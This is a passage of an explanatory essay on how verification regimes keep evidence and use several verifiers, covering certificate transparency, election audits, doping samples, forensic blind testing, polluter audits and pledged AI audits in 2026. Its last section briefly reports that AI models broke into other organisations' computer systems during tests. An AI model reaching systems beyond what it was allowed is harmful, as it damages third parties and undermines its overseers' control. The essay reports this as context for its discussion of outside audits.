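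Iran answered that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

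Iran may be hiding something, or it may fear that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose targets, or both. Inspectors cannot use the Additional Protocol to find out because Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Without access, the agency cannot verify how much of it remains or where it is.

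## Records that allow past verdicts to be checked again

Some verdicts, unlike the IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium, can be checked again for years because someone kept the evidence. This works best when someone other than the verifier keeps it. The intruder at DigiNotar could edit the company's own logs, and the Massachusetts laboratory that certified breath-testing machines also chose which of its worksheets the court saw.

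People who design web security, elections and drug testing in sport have all looked for ways to keep evidence that a verifier cannot secretly alter. The web's system is the most elaborate because its designers assumed the record-keepers might cheat too.

### Public logs of certificates

After the DigiNotar affair, engineers at Google looked for a way to expose forged certificates. Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency* why they rejected notary projects. A notary that has never seen a certificate can't tell whether it is forged or newly renewed, and asking the notary delays each page load. Google chose instead to have every certificate published in logs that anyone can read, so that a website's owner can see whether an authority has issued a certificate for the site without permission.

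This system, Certificate Transparency, works in five steps.

1. The certificate authority checks the applicant and prepares a "precertificate", which has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise, called a signed certificate timestamp, to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
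3. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks the promises as well as the authority's signature, and rejects a certificate that has too few.
5. Website owners, researchers and monitoring services search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

A certificate has to contain the logs' promises, but a log has to receive the certificate before it can issue a promise. The precertificate solves this circular problem, according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*.

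Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three logs for longer ones. At least two different organisations must run those logs. To use a forged certificate in secret, an attacker would therefore have to control a certificate authority and logs at two other organisations, or steal their keys.

A promise is weaker evidence than proof that the entry is already in the log. Laurie writes that Google first planned to put that proof in each certificate. But a log keeps copies in several places, and bringing them into agreement during a network failure could take hours or days. The certificate authorities found that delay unacceptable.

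### How a log proves that it has not changed

The logs would be poor evidence if their operators could delete or alter an entry without anyone noticing. The logs prevent this with a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

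Suppose a log holds four certificates. The operator hashes each of them to get a, b, c and d, then hashes those in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together. If H is the hash function, the calculation is

g = H(a, b)

h = H(c, d)

k = H(g, h)

The last value, k, is the root of the tree. Changing any certificate would change its own hash, then the hash above it, then the root. The operator signs the root and publishes it, so anyone who saves those 32 bytes has a fingerprint of the whole log. (Real logs add one byte before hashing a certificate and a different byte before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

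An inclusion proof shows that a particular certificate is in the log. For the third certificate, the operator supplies only d and g. The person checking hashes the certificate to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the certificate must be in the tree, because nobody could have found a false d and g that lead to the same root.

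Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof has two hashes for a log of four certificates, three for eight, and 30 for 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion. Those 30 hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that the log still contains everything it contained before. In an example from *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification of the system, a log of four certificates grows to seven. The new root is H(k, l), where k is the old root and l is the combined hash of the three new certificates. Somebody who saved k needs only l to check the new root. If the operator had altered one of the first four certificates, the old part of the tree would no longer hash to k, and the operator could find no l that made the hashes match. Most consistency proofs need more than one hash, but even for a billion entries they need no more than 31.

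These proofs do not catch an operator who keeps two versions of the log. One version could include a forged certificate so that the victim's browser accepts it, while the other omits it so that the website's owner doesn't notice. Each version would be consistent with its own past. Laurie had written that nobody needs to trust the logs because anyone can check them, and suggested that browsers and websites should "gossip" about which roots they had seen. But in their specification, Laurie and colleagues left such checks to future work and conceded that until then each log is a trusted third party. Google does some of the checking itself. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, describes a system that tests whether logs include the certificates their operators promised to add and whether the logs' trees are consistent. Staff aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

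### The failure of a DigiCert log

In May 2020 an attacker broke into the system that managed the servers for one of DigiCert's logs. The company found out the next day and announced it at once. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reported that the attacker could have taken the log's signing key. The attacker had been running other programs on the machines and did not seem to have noticed the key, but DigiCert couldn't prove that, so it asked browser makers to assume the key had been taken.

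A thief with the key could have signed promises for forged certificates and never logged them, but Chrome's developers did not have to work out whether this had happened. Under the rules of the time, a certificate with promises built into it needed at least two, including one from a log still in good standing. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) announced that promises from the damaged log would no longer meet the second condition, although older ones would still count towards the total. Every certificate that relied on the log also had a promise from a working one, so no website with promises built into its certificate had to do anything. Rejecting all of the log's promises would have broken millions of certificates.

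One participant in the discussion noticed that Chrome's cut-off fell about 24 hours after the break-in, so Chrome would still accept some promises made with a possibly stolen key. O'Brien replied that an earlier date would not have protected anyone, because Chrome was already relying on the other log. The date only determined which certificates continued to work.

This case comes about as close to graceful degradation as any so far. The loss was known in advance and did not depend on when the attacker arrived or what they took. Intent was also irrelevant under Chrome's policy. O'Brien wrote that Chrome cannot tell an accident from deliberate misbehaviour, so it treats nearly all log failures as deliberate. The affected certificates lost their margin of safety, and some would have stopped working if their other logs had failed before the certificates expired.

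Logs also fail for more ordinary reasons. Chrome retired another DigiCert log in July 2025 after errors that *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) describes as unrecoverable.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare, an American internet company, runs a widely used service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) noted that three were still valid.

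Cloudflare should have been unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates, since it runs its own certificate logs and a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits three mistakes. Its warning system ignored certificates for IP addresses. It had not filtered the warnings well enough for staff to keep up with them. Because there were so many warnings, it had not switched them on for all its own domains. Cloudflare's staff also misjudged the first two reports of the certificates from outsiders.

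Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not confirm this but found no sign that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. The danger was also limited because Chrome, Firefox and Apple did not accept Fina's certificates by default, though Microsoft did.

The logs were very useful once somebody checked them, although they had not prompted anybody to do so. Within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, Cloudflare had a list of nine of the 12 certificates. It soon found the other three and checked that no authority had logged an unauthorised certificate for any of its other names. DigiNotar's investigators never managed to produce a complete list.

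Cloudflare's list was complete only if Fina had logged every certificate, and most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged. Cloudflare called the detection lucky, and Fina's explanation implies that publishing the certificates was part of the mistake. Authorities have since had to log more. In June 2026, DigiCert began logging all its public website certificates, including test ones, because of Google's rules. Those rules apply only to authorities that want Chrome to accept their certificates.

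Watching the logs for unfamiliar certificates isn't always enough either. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) tried small numbers until one fitted the public certificate, and found that one of eMudhra's secret keys was the number 4. The certificates passed every ordinary format check, so the only way to find the flaw was to guess the keys, and nobody reported doing so for a year and a half.

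People can find unauthorised certificates in the logs much faster when they are actively looking. In late September 2026, attackers took control of the systems that direct internet traffic for addresses ending in .gh, .sl and .as, and used them to obtain certificates for Google and other organisations. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that Google had blocked the certificates it knew of and disclosed the attacks by 6 October, two weeks after they began. Google also used the logs to find other possible victims. The news site iTnews then counted 32 certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked ones, although nobody has reproduced the count.

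### Voting without trusting the software

The problem is harder in elections. A website owner can recognise a forged certificate for the site, but because ballots are secret, nobody can pick out the wrong votes in the results. If a machine records a vote incorrectly and there is no other record, the voter's actual choice is lost.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of NIST proposed a standard for voting systems in 2006. They called a system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome of an election. The software can still be wrong, as long as the error leaves evidence that someone could find. Minnesota drivers waited years for a ruling on the source code of the machines used to test their breath. A software-independent system would let them check the result without first settling what the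 code does.

In a 2006 election for Congress, paperless touchscreen machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote for about 18,000 people who had voted in other races. The winning margin was 369 votes. A confusing screen layout may have made people skip the race, or the machines may have lost their votes. Investigators found no software fault to explain this, but they had no independent record of voters' choices to check the machines' totals against.

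Rivest and Wack also defined a strong form, in which officials can correct a detected error without holding the election again. North Carolina needed this in 2004, when a machine in Carteret County ran out of memory and lost 4,438 votes. Nobody could recover the votes even though the error was known, and the margin in one statewide race was only 2,287 votes. The state argued for months about a new vote until the trailing candidate conceded.

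Paper ballots that voters mark by hand and machines count usually meet the strong standard, because people can count the paper again. Paper printed by a machine is less reliable evidence, since a faulty machine could print the wrong name. Like certificates, printed ballots protect people only if somebody reads them. In 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters would report such errors, using a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only about 7 per cent of the voters told a poll worker that something was wrong.

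### Checking an election with 600 ballots

Recounting every paper ballot is slow. A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample first, and moves to a full hand count if the sample doesn't support the reported result strongly enough. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. With a limit of 5 per cent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full count, whatever caused the error, provided that the ballots are intact and the sampling is random.

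Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published BRAVO, a method for auditing elections, in 2012. In a contest with two candidates and no blank ballots, say the reported winner has 55 per cent of the vote. The auditors keep a running score, T, which starts at 1, and draw ballots at random. They multiply T by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, for each vote for the reported winner, and by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, for each vote for the loser. They stop and confirm the result when T reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

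T is a likelihood ratio, like the one in Bayes' rule, that compares the reported result with a tie. After ten ballots with six for the winner, T is 1.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 1.16, which is almost no evidence for the reported result.

If the election was really a tie, half the draws multiply T by 1.1 and half by 0.9. The average multiplier is 1, so T should stay at 1 on average. If T reached 20 in more than one audit in 20, its average would be above 1, so the chance of wrongly confirming a winner is at most 5 per cent. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is smaller still.

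The logarithm of T shows how long a correct result takes to confirm. Each ballot adds 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 on average, which is about 0.005. T reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches about 3, so the audit needs about 3/0.005, or 600, ballots. This is an average, and an unlucky audit may need many more. The number of people who voted hardly matters, but the margin matters a great deal:

| Reported winner's share | Average number of ballots at a 5% risk limit |
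|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 52% | 3,800 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

More detailed records let auditors use a smaller sample. If the voting system keeps a separate electronic record of each ballot, auditors can compare individual ballots with their records. They then need to check only about 60 ballots for the same 55 per cent result, as long as they find no errors.

In 2020, Georgia had to audit a presidential result in which Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point. With a margin that small, BRAVO would have needed a sample of about a million ballots on average, and officials decided to count all five million by hand. They found about 2,600 unscanned ballots in one county and confirmed that Biden had won. Because the paper ballots had been kept, officials could correct the error without a new election, but Trump still rejected the result, and national polls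 long afterwards found that most Republicans doubted Biden's victory.

### Keeping half the sample

In sports drug testing, the athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. A laboratory tests the A sample. If it finds a banned substance, the athlete can demand a test of the B sample and attend it or send a representative. If the second test does not confirm the first, the case normally ends there. The runner Bernard Lagat missed the 2003 world championships after his A sample tested positive for the hormone EPO, and was cleared when the B sample failed to confirm the result.

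Authorities can also keep samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods, which can correct both false alarms and false clearances. The International Olympic Committee did this with urine from the 2008 and 2012 Games and caught more than a hundred athletes whom the original tests had cleared.

The system failed at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi because the host country's laboratory held the samples. According to an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency, Russian officials passed bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps and replaced the urine with clean samples. Scratches inside some caps and impossible levels of salt in the urine later exposed the scheme. But in 2018 sport's highest court annulled the penalties of 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each of them was too weak.

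Police normally don't keep the breath they test for alcohol. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), drivers argued that the state should have saved some of their breath for retesting, which was technically possible. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It thought a second test would seldom help a driver because the machines were accurate, and that drivers could challenge a result in other ways, such as by examining the machine's calibration records.

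The Massachusetts laboratory later withheld those records. The Court's reasoning is stronger where the state keeps good data, as in Minnesota, where the laboratory used stored control measurements in 2025 to recalculate doubtful tests. But control measurements can only show whether the machine was working, not whether a driver's breath contained alcohol from the mouth. A saved sample would contain the same alcohol, so keeping the breath would have made it possible to repeat the measurement but not to correct a badly taken sample.

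### What it costs to keep evidence

Storage can be expensive. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reported that Let's Encrypt was spending almost a million dollars a year on its original logs, and that half a year's entries could take up 7 to 10 terabytes. When too many people tried to read a whole log, they overloaded it, so the operators had to limit access even though the logs are meant to be read. A newer design stores the log as ordinary files, and Feisty Duck, which publishes a security newsletter, put the cost of one such log at about $10,000 a year. Somebody also has to keep the logs after their certificates expire. Google holds copies of many old ones, but Valsorda (2025), in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, thought this unsustainable in the long run and proposed giving them to the Internet Archive.

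Privacy is a harder problem because evidence that helps with rechecking can often be used for spying too. Certificate logs reveal the names of servers that companies might prefer to keep private. Stored urine contains medical information and DNA. In elections, the individual ballot records that reduce an audit from 600 ballots to 60 can also help vote buyers, who can tell a voter to fill in the minor races in an unusual pattern and then look for that pattern in the published records. Officials can reduce these risks by letting auditors see records that the public can't, but then the public has to trust the auditors.

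A verifier may also object that open records will make it look worse than a competitor that keeps none. Such records expose more failures, and as the psychology experiments showed, bad news usually lowers trust more than good news raises it. After DigiCert disclosed the break-in at its log, one participant in Rowley's discussion asked whether the people responsible had worked on any of its other systems. This was a reasonable question about common causes, but others objected that asking it would make people afraid to admit mistakes.

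The usual reply is that each small failure will seem less alarming if verifiers disclose them routinely. Certificate authorities already do this. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt disclosed in *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) that it had missed a deadline for adding a statement to its policy documents, and the announcement received nine likes. Mozilla (2025) counted 50 compliance incidents in one report to an industry group, including nine failures to follow policy. Browser makers did not remove an authority after each of these incidents.

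That is some evidence that experts can treat disclosures as routine, but it is weaker evidence about the general public, who don't read these reports. Google cited a pattern of failures across these reports when it dropped Entrust, which gives other authorities a reason to disclose less.

Hospitals provide better evidence that openness need not be ruinous. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new compensation claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan. Patients also received explanations and sometimes money, so the study can't show that hearing about errors more often made people less alarmed by them.

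A stronger argument for public records is that they can supply the denominator missing from most scandals. Someone who learns of 12 bad certificates can look up how many the authority issued, and an election auditor can report how many ballots matched. These figures don't reveal every failure, but they give people who rely on the verdicts more than headlines by which to judge a known one.

Becoming used to small failures also carries a risk, because people who see a minor disclosure every week may give a serious one no more attention than the rest. Cloudflare received so many harmless warnings about certificates that it left some of them switched off.

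## Using several verifiers, and what they have in common

Retained evidence helps people sort good verdicts from bad after a verifier has failed. A regime can also have several verifiers check the same claim, so that one verifier's mistake doesn't decide the outcome. Chrome does this by requiring promises from more than one certificate log. The protection depends on the verifiers being independent, because verifiers that share a weakness tend to miss the same things.

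### What a second and third opinion are worth

Suppose three verifiers check every claim, and each misses 10 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another, the probability that all three miss the same violation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each verifier's misses come from a common cause, such as a flaw in software that all three use. That flaw lets 1 per cent of violations (0.1 × 0.1) past all of them. Each verifier misses another 9 per cent for independent reasons, and all three miss the same violation this way about 0.07 per cent of the time (0.09³). Together, the three miss about 1.07 per cent of violations, or one in 93. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures that have a common cause.

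Adding more verifiers of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Verifiers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

A verifier that uses a different method still helps a lot. If the fourth verifier also misses 10 per cent of violations but does not use the flawed software, all four miss only one violation in 930. Even a fourth verifier that misses half of all violations brings the figure to one in 186, which no number of verifiers using the flawed software could achieve. Seismologists found the same with Soviet nuclear tests. Adding stations that measured P waves would have repeated the error about the rock, but measuring Rayleigh waves helped to expose it.

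### False alarms and shopping

Several verifiers also produce more false alarms than one. If three independent verifiers each wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest subjects, and relying parties act on any accusation, they will act against about 14 per cent of honest subjects. Relying parties can reduce this share by acting only when verifiers agree, but then more violators escape.

| Rule for three independent verifiers | Violators who escape | Honest subjects accused |
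|---|---|---|
| One accusation is enough | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two must accuse | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must accuse | 27% | 0.01% |

A single verifier would miss 10 per cent of violators and accuse 5 per cent of honest subjects. A majority vote lowers both error rates.

The last row also applies when claimants can choose among verifiers. A violator who can try each verifier in turn, and show relying parties only the clearance, needs just one of the three to make a mistake. With ten verifiers to try, 65 per cent of violators would get through. Web certificates worked like this in 2011, since any one authority's signature was enough. The problem is worse if verifiers compete for customers, because a lenient verifier will attract more of them.

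### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

From the late 1970s, some computer scientists hoped to make software extremely reliable by having several people write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. The method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

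Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million simulated inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

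The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

Four students made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Some of the programs that failed together came from different universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's version shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder.

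Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise. They said a stricter process with better testing would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. UCLA's largest study had published no test of statistical independence, and its specification had told programmers which algorithms to use, leaving the programs less room to differ.

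The best answer to the objection was a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and had one of the critics on its team. According to Knight and Leveson, this team also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on about 40, a roughly 17-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one input, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

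A regime can seldom use its own record to measure how independent its verifiers are, because joint failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. American regulators expect critical systems on airliners to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and one machine would take over 100,000 years to run that long. Verifiers fail more often than that, but a regime would still need several hundred known violations to tell whether three verifiers jointly miss one in 1,000 or one in 93, and no weapons inspectorate has had that many.

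Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If the same AI model wrote the versions, it would be an obvious possible common cause of their failures.

### Planted cases in Houston

A regime that lacks a long record of known violations can create one by planting test cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has done this since 2015. Accredited laboratories have to test their staff, but the staff usually know when they are taking a test and may work differently then.

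*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents cases and mixes them with real ones. It sends in tubes of blood with a known alcohol content under made-up names. For fingerprint cases, volunteers leave their own prints, which the local police database lists under aliases. Analysts spotted some early test cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff began to write messily, sometimes with the wrong hand. An analyst who recognises a test wins a gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar.

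By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 planted cases. Analysts had recognised 51 of them as planted, and the laboratory rated every result satisfactory.

That record is less impressive than it looks, because "satisfactory" does not always mean the analyst found the right answer. Fingerprint examiners run a print through a search program, which returns a list of candidates. If the right person isn't on the list, the laboratory counts a failure to find that person as satisfactory. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary by an American forensic statistics centre, covers 376 planted prints. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, and only twice overlooked the right person when the program had listed them. But they found no match for 41 per cent of the prints, with the right person in the database. The program had put that person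 among its top ten candidates only 42 per cent of the time.

A second examiner given the same list would have missed the same people. In the beta-factor model's terms, nearly all of these misses had a common cause, so hiring more or better examiners would hardly have reduced them. The planted cases revealed this because they tested the search program along with the people who used it.

The firearms section, which compares marks on bullets and cartridge cases to see whether they came from the same gun, has a similar gap in its results. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" for 119 of 386 matching pairs and 106 of 143 non-matching ones. The laboratory accepts that answer if the marks are too poor for a firm conclusion, and it had deliberately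 made many of the comparisons difficult. Still, a suspect whose gun had not fired the bullet would have been excluded only about a quarter of the time.

The legal blog For-Sci-Law (2022) reports that examiners wrongly matched none of the 143 non-matching pairs in the results. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same bullet can appear in several comparisons.

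Examiners also seem to answer differently when they recognise a test. A 2025 reanalysis of the Houston data found that they were 43.5 per cent more likely to say "inconclusive" when they did, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). The finding rests on a handful of examiners. Other specialists dispute it, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. If it is right, ordinary tests can make a laboratory look more accurate than it is, because an "inconclusive" answer isn't recorded as an error.

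The laboratory also tested what happens when a second firearms examiner works independently. Normally the second examiner sees the first one's notes before confirming the result. In 40 cases the laboratory hid the notes, and in eight of them the two examiners reached different conclusions. They settled all eight by discussion. When the second examiner can read the first one's conclusion, some disagreements like these may go unnoticed, and the second signature then adds little assurance.

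Planted cases are fairly cheap. The blood tubes cost almost $29,000 in 2018, and supplies for all the other sections cost about $1,100. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme also needs at least two full-time staff.

### Who pays the auditor

Planted cases can expose a verifier that lacks skill or good tools, but they are less useful against one that knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. The best evidence on that problem comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants have had to commission yearly environmental audits since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted there with the state's pollution regulator.

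Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant and allowed the regulator to disqualify firms for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

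- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges' readings showed that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, and plants, especially the dirtiest, responded by polluting less.

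Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them. So the false reports didn't come only from a few dishonest firms that the regulator could have removed. If the regulator had disqualified one, the plant would have hired another with the same reason to be lenient. The three-year limit had achieved so little because the plant chose the next auditor too.

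Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who faces repeat readings still gains from a lenient reputation if plants hire the auditors. Some false reporting continued after the reform. Auditors under the new system put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

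Central assignment introduces a common cause of failure, because a corrupt official who assigns and pays the auditors could compromise every audit in the state. Gujarat reduced this risk when it adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits which plant.

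### Losing one verifier

Whether a regime can do without a verifier depends on what the remaining ones share with it. If four verifiers with the error rates used earlier all use the same method, they jointly miss one violation in 99, and dropping one raises that only to one in 93. But if the exposed failure lies in the method, relying parties can no longer rely on any of the four.

If two verifiers use one method and two use another, and the pairs share no cause of failure, all four together miss about one violation in 3,000. If any one verifier is removed, the other three together miss one in 550. If a scandal discredits a whole method, the remaining pair still misses only one in 55, and the regime continues with weaker but known protection.

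The substitutes also need enough capacity to take over, and the claimant must not choose them. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, audit firms offered to do more of the centrally paid work than was available. The state also limited each audit team to 15 plants a year. If a team was found inventing readings, the regulator would have to replace at most 15 of that year's reports, unless the rest of the firm was doing the same. The web had no such cap on certificate authorities, so one as large as GoDaddy was much harder to replace.

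## AI audits in late 2026 and what they depend on

Six American technology companies have promised to hire outside auditors for their AI systems by 31 December 2026. Each company will choose its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Some outside scrutiny has already begun, partly because AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026.

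### Pledges and laws

The promise comes from an accord that President Trump and the companies' leaders announced on 29 September. The accord covers independent audits and protections against unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), as well as internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

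The accord gave no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and include no date for finishing an audit. A company can meet the pledge to hire an auditor by signing a contract, before the auditor has examined anything.

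Several laws are binding, but most of them don't require an outside audit.

| Rule | Binding? | Main requirements | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Internal controls, monitoring team, board review | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No yearly audit |
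| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Yes | Similar to California and New York | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Yes | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | European Commission can evaluate models itself |

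Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission has the strongest penalties. It can restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

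The accord does not define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same pledge with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and might benefit from stricter entry requirements, but Krywko likewise reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, so nobody has tested which auditors its law will accept.

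### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that every audit state how sure readers can be of its conclusions. They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; conclusions mostly concern one system | Yes, the best current practice |
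| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across all relevant systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out any deception that matters | No |

An auditor at the lower levels can catch a developer's honest mistakes and probably some lies. But no auditor can yet rule out serious deception, so a customer who reads a clean report still has to assume that the company hid nothing important.

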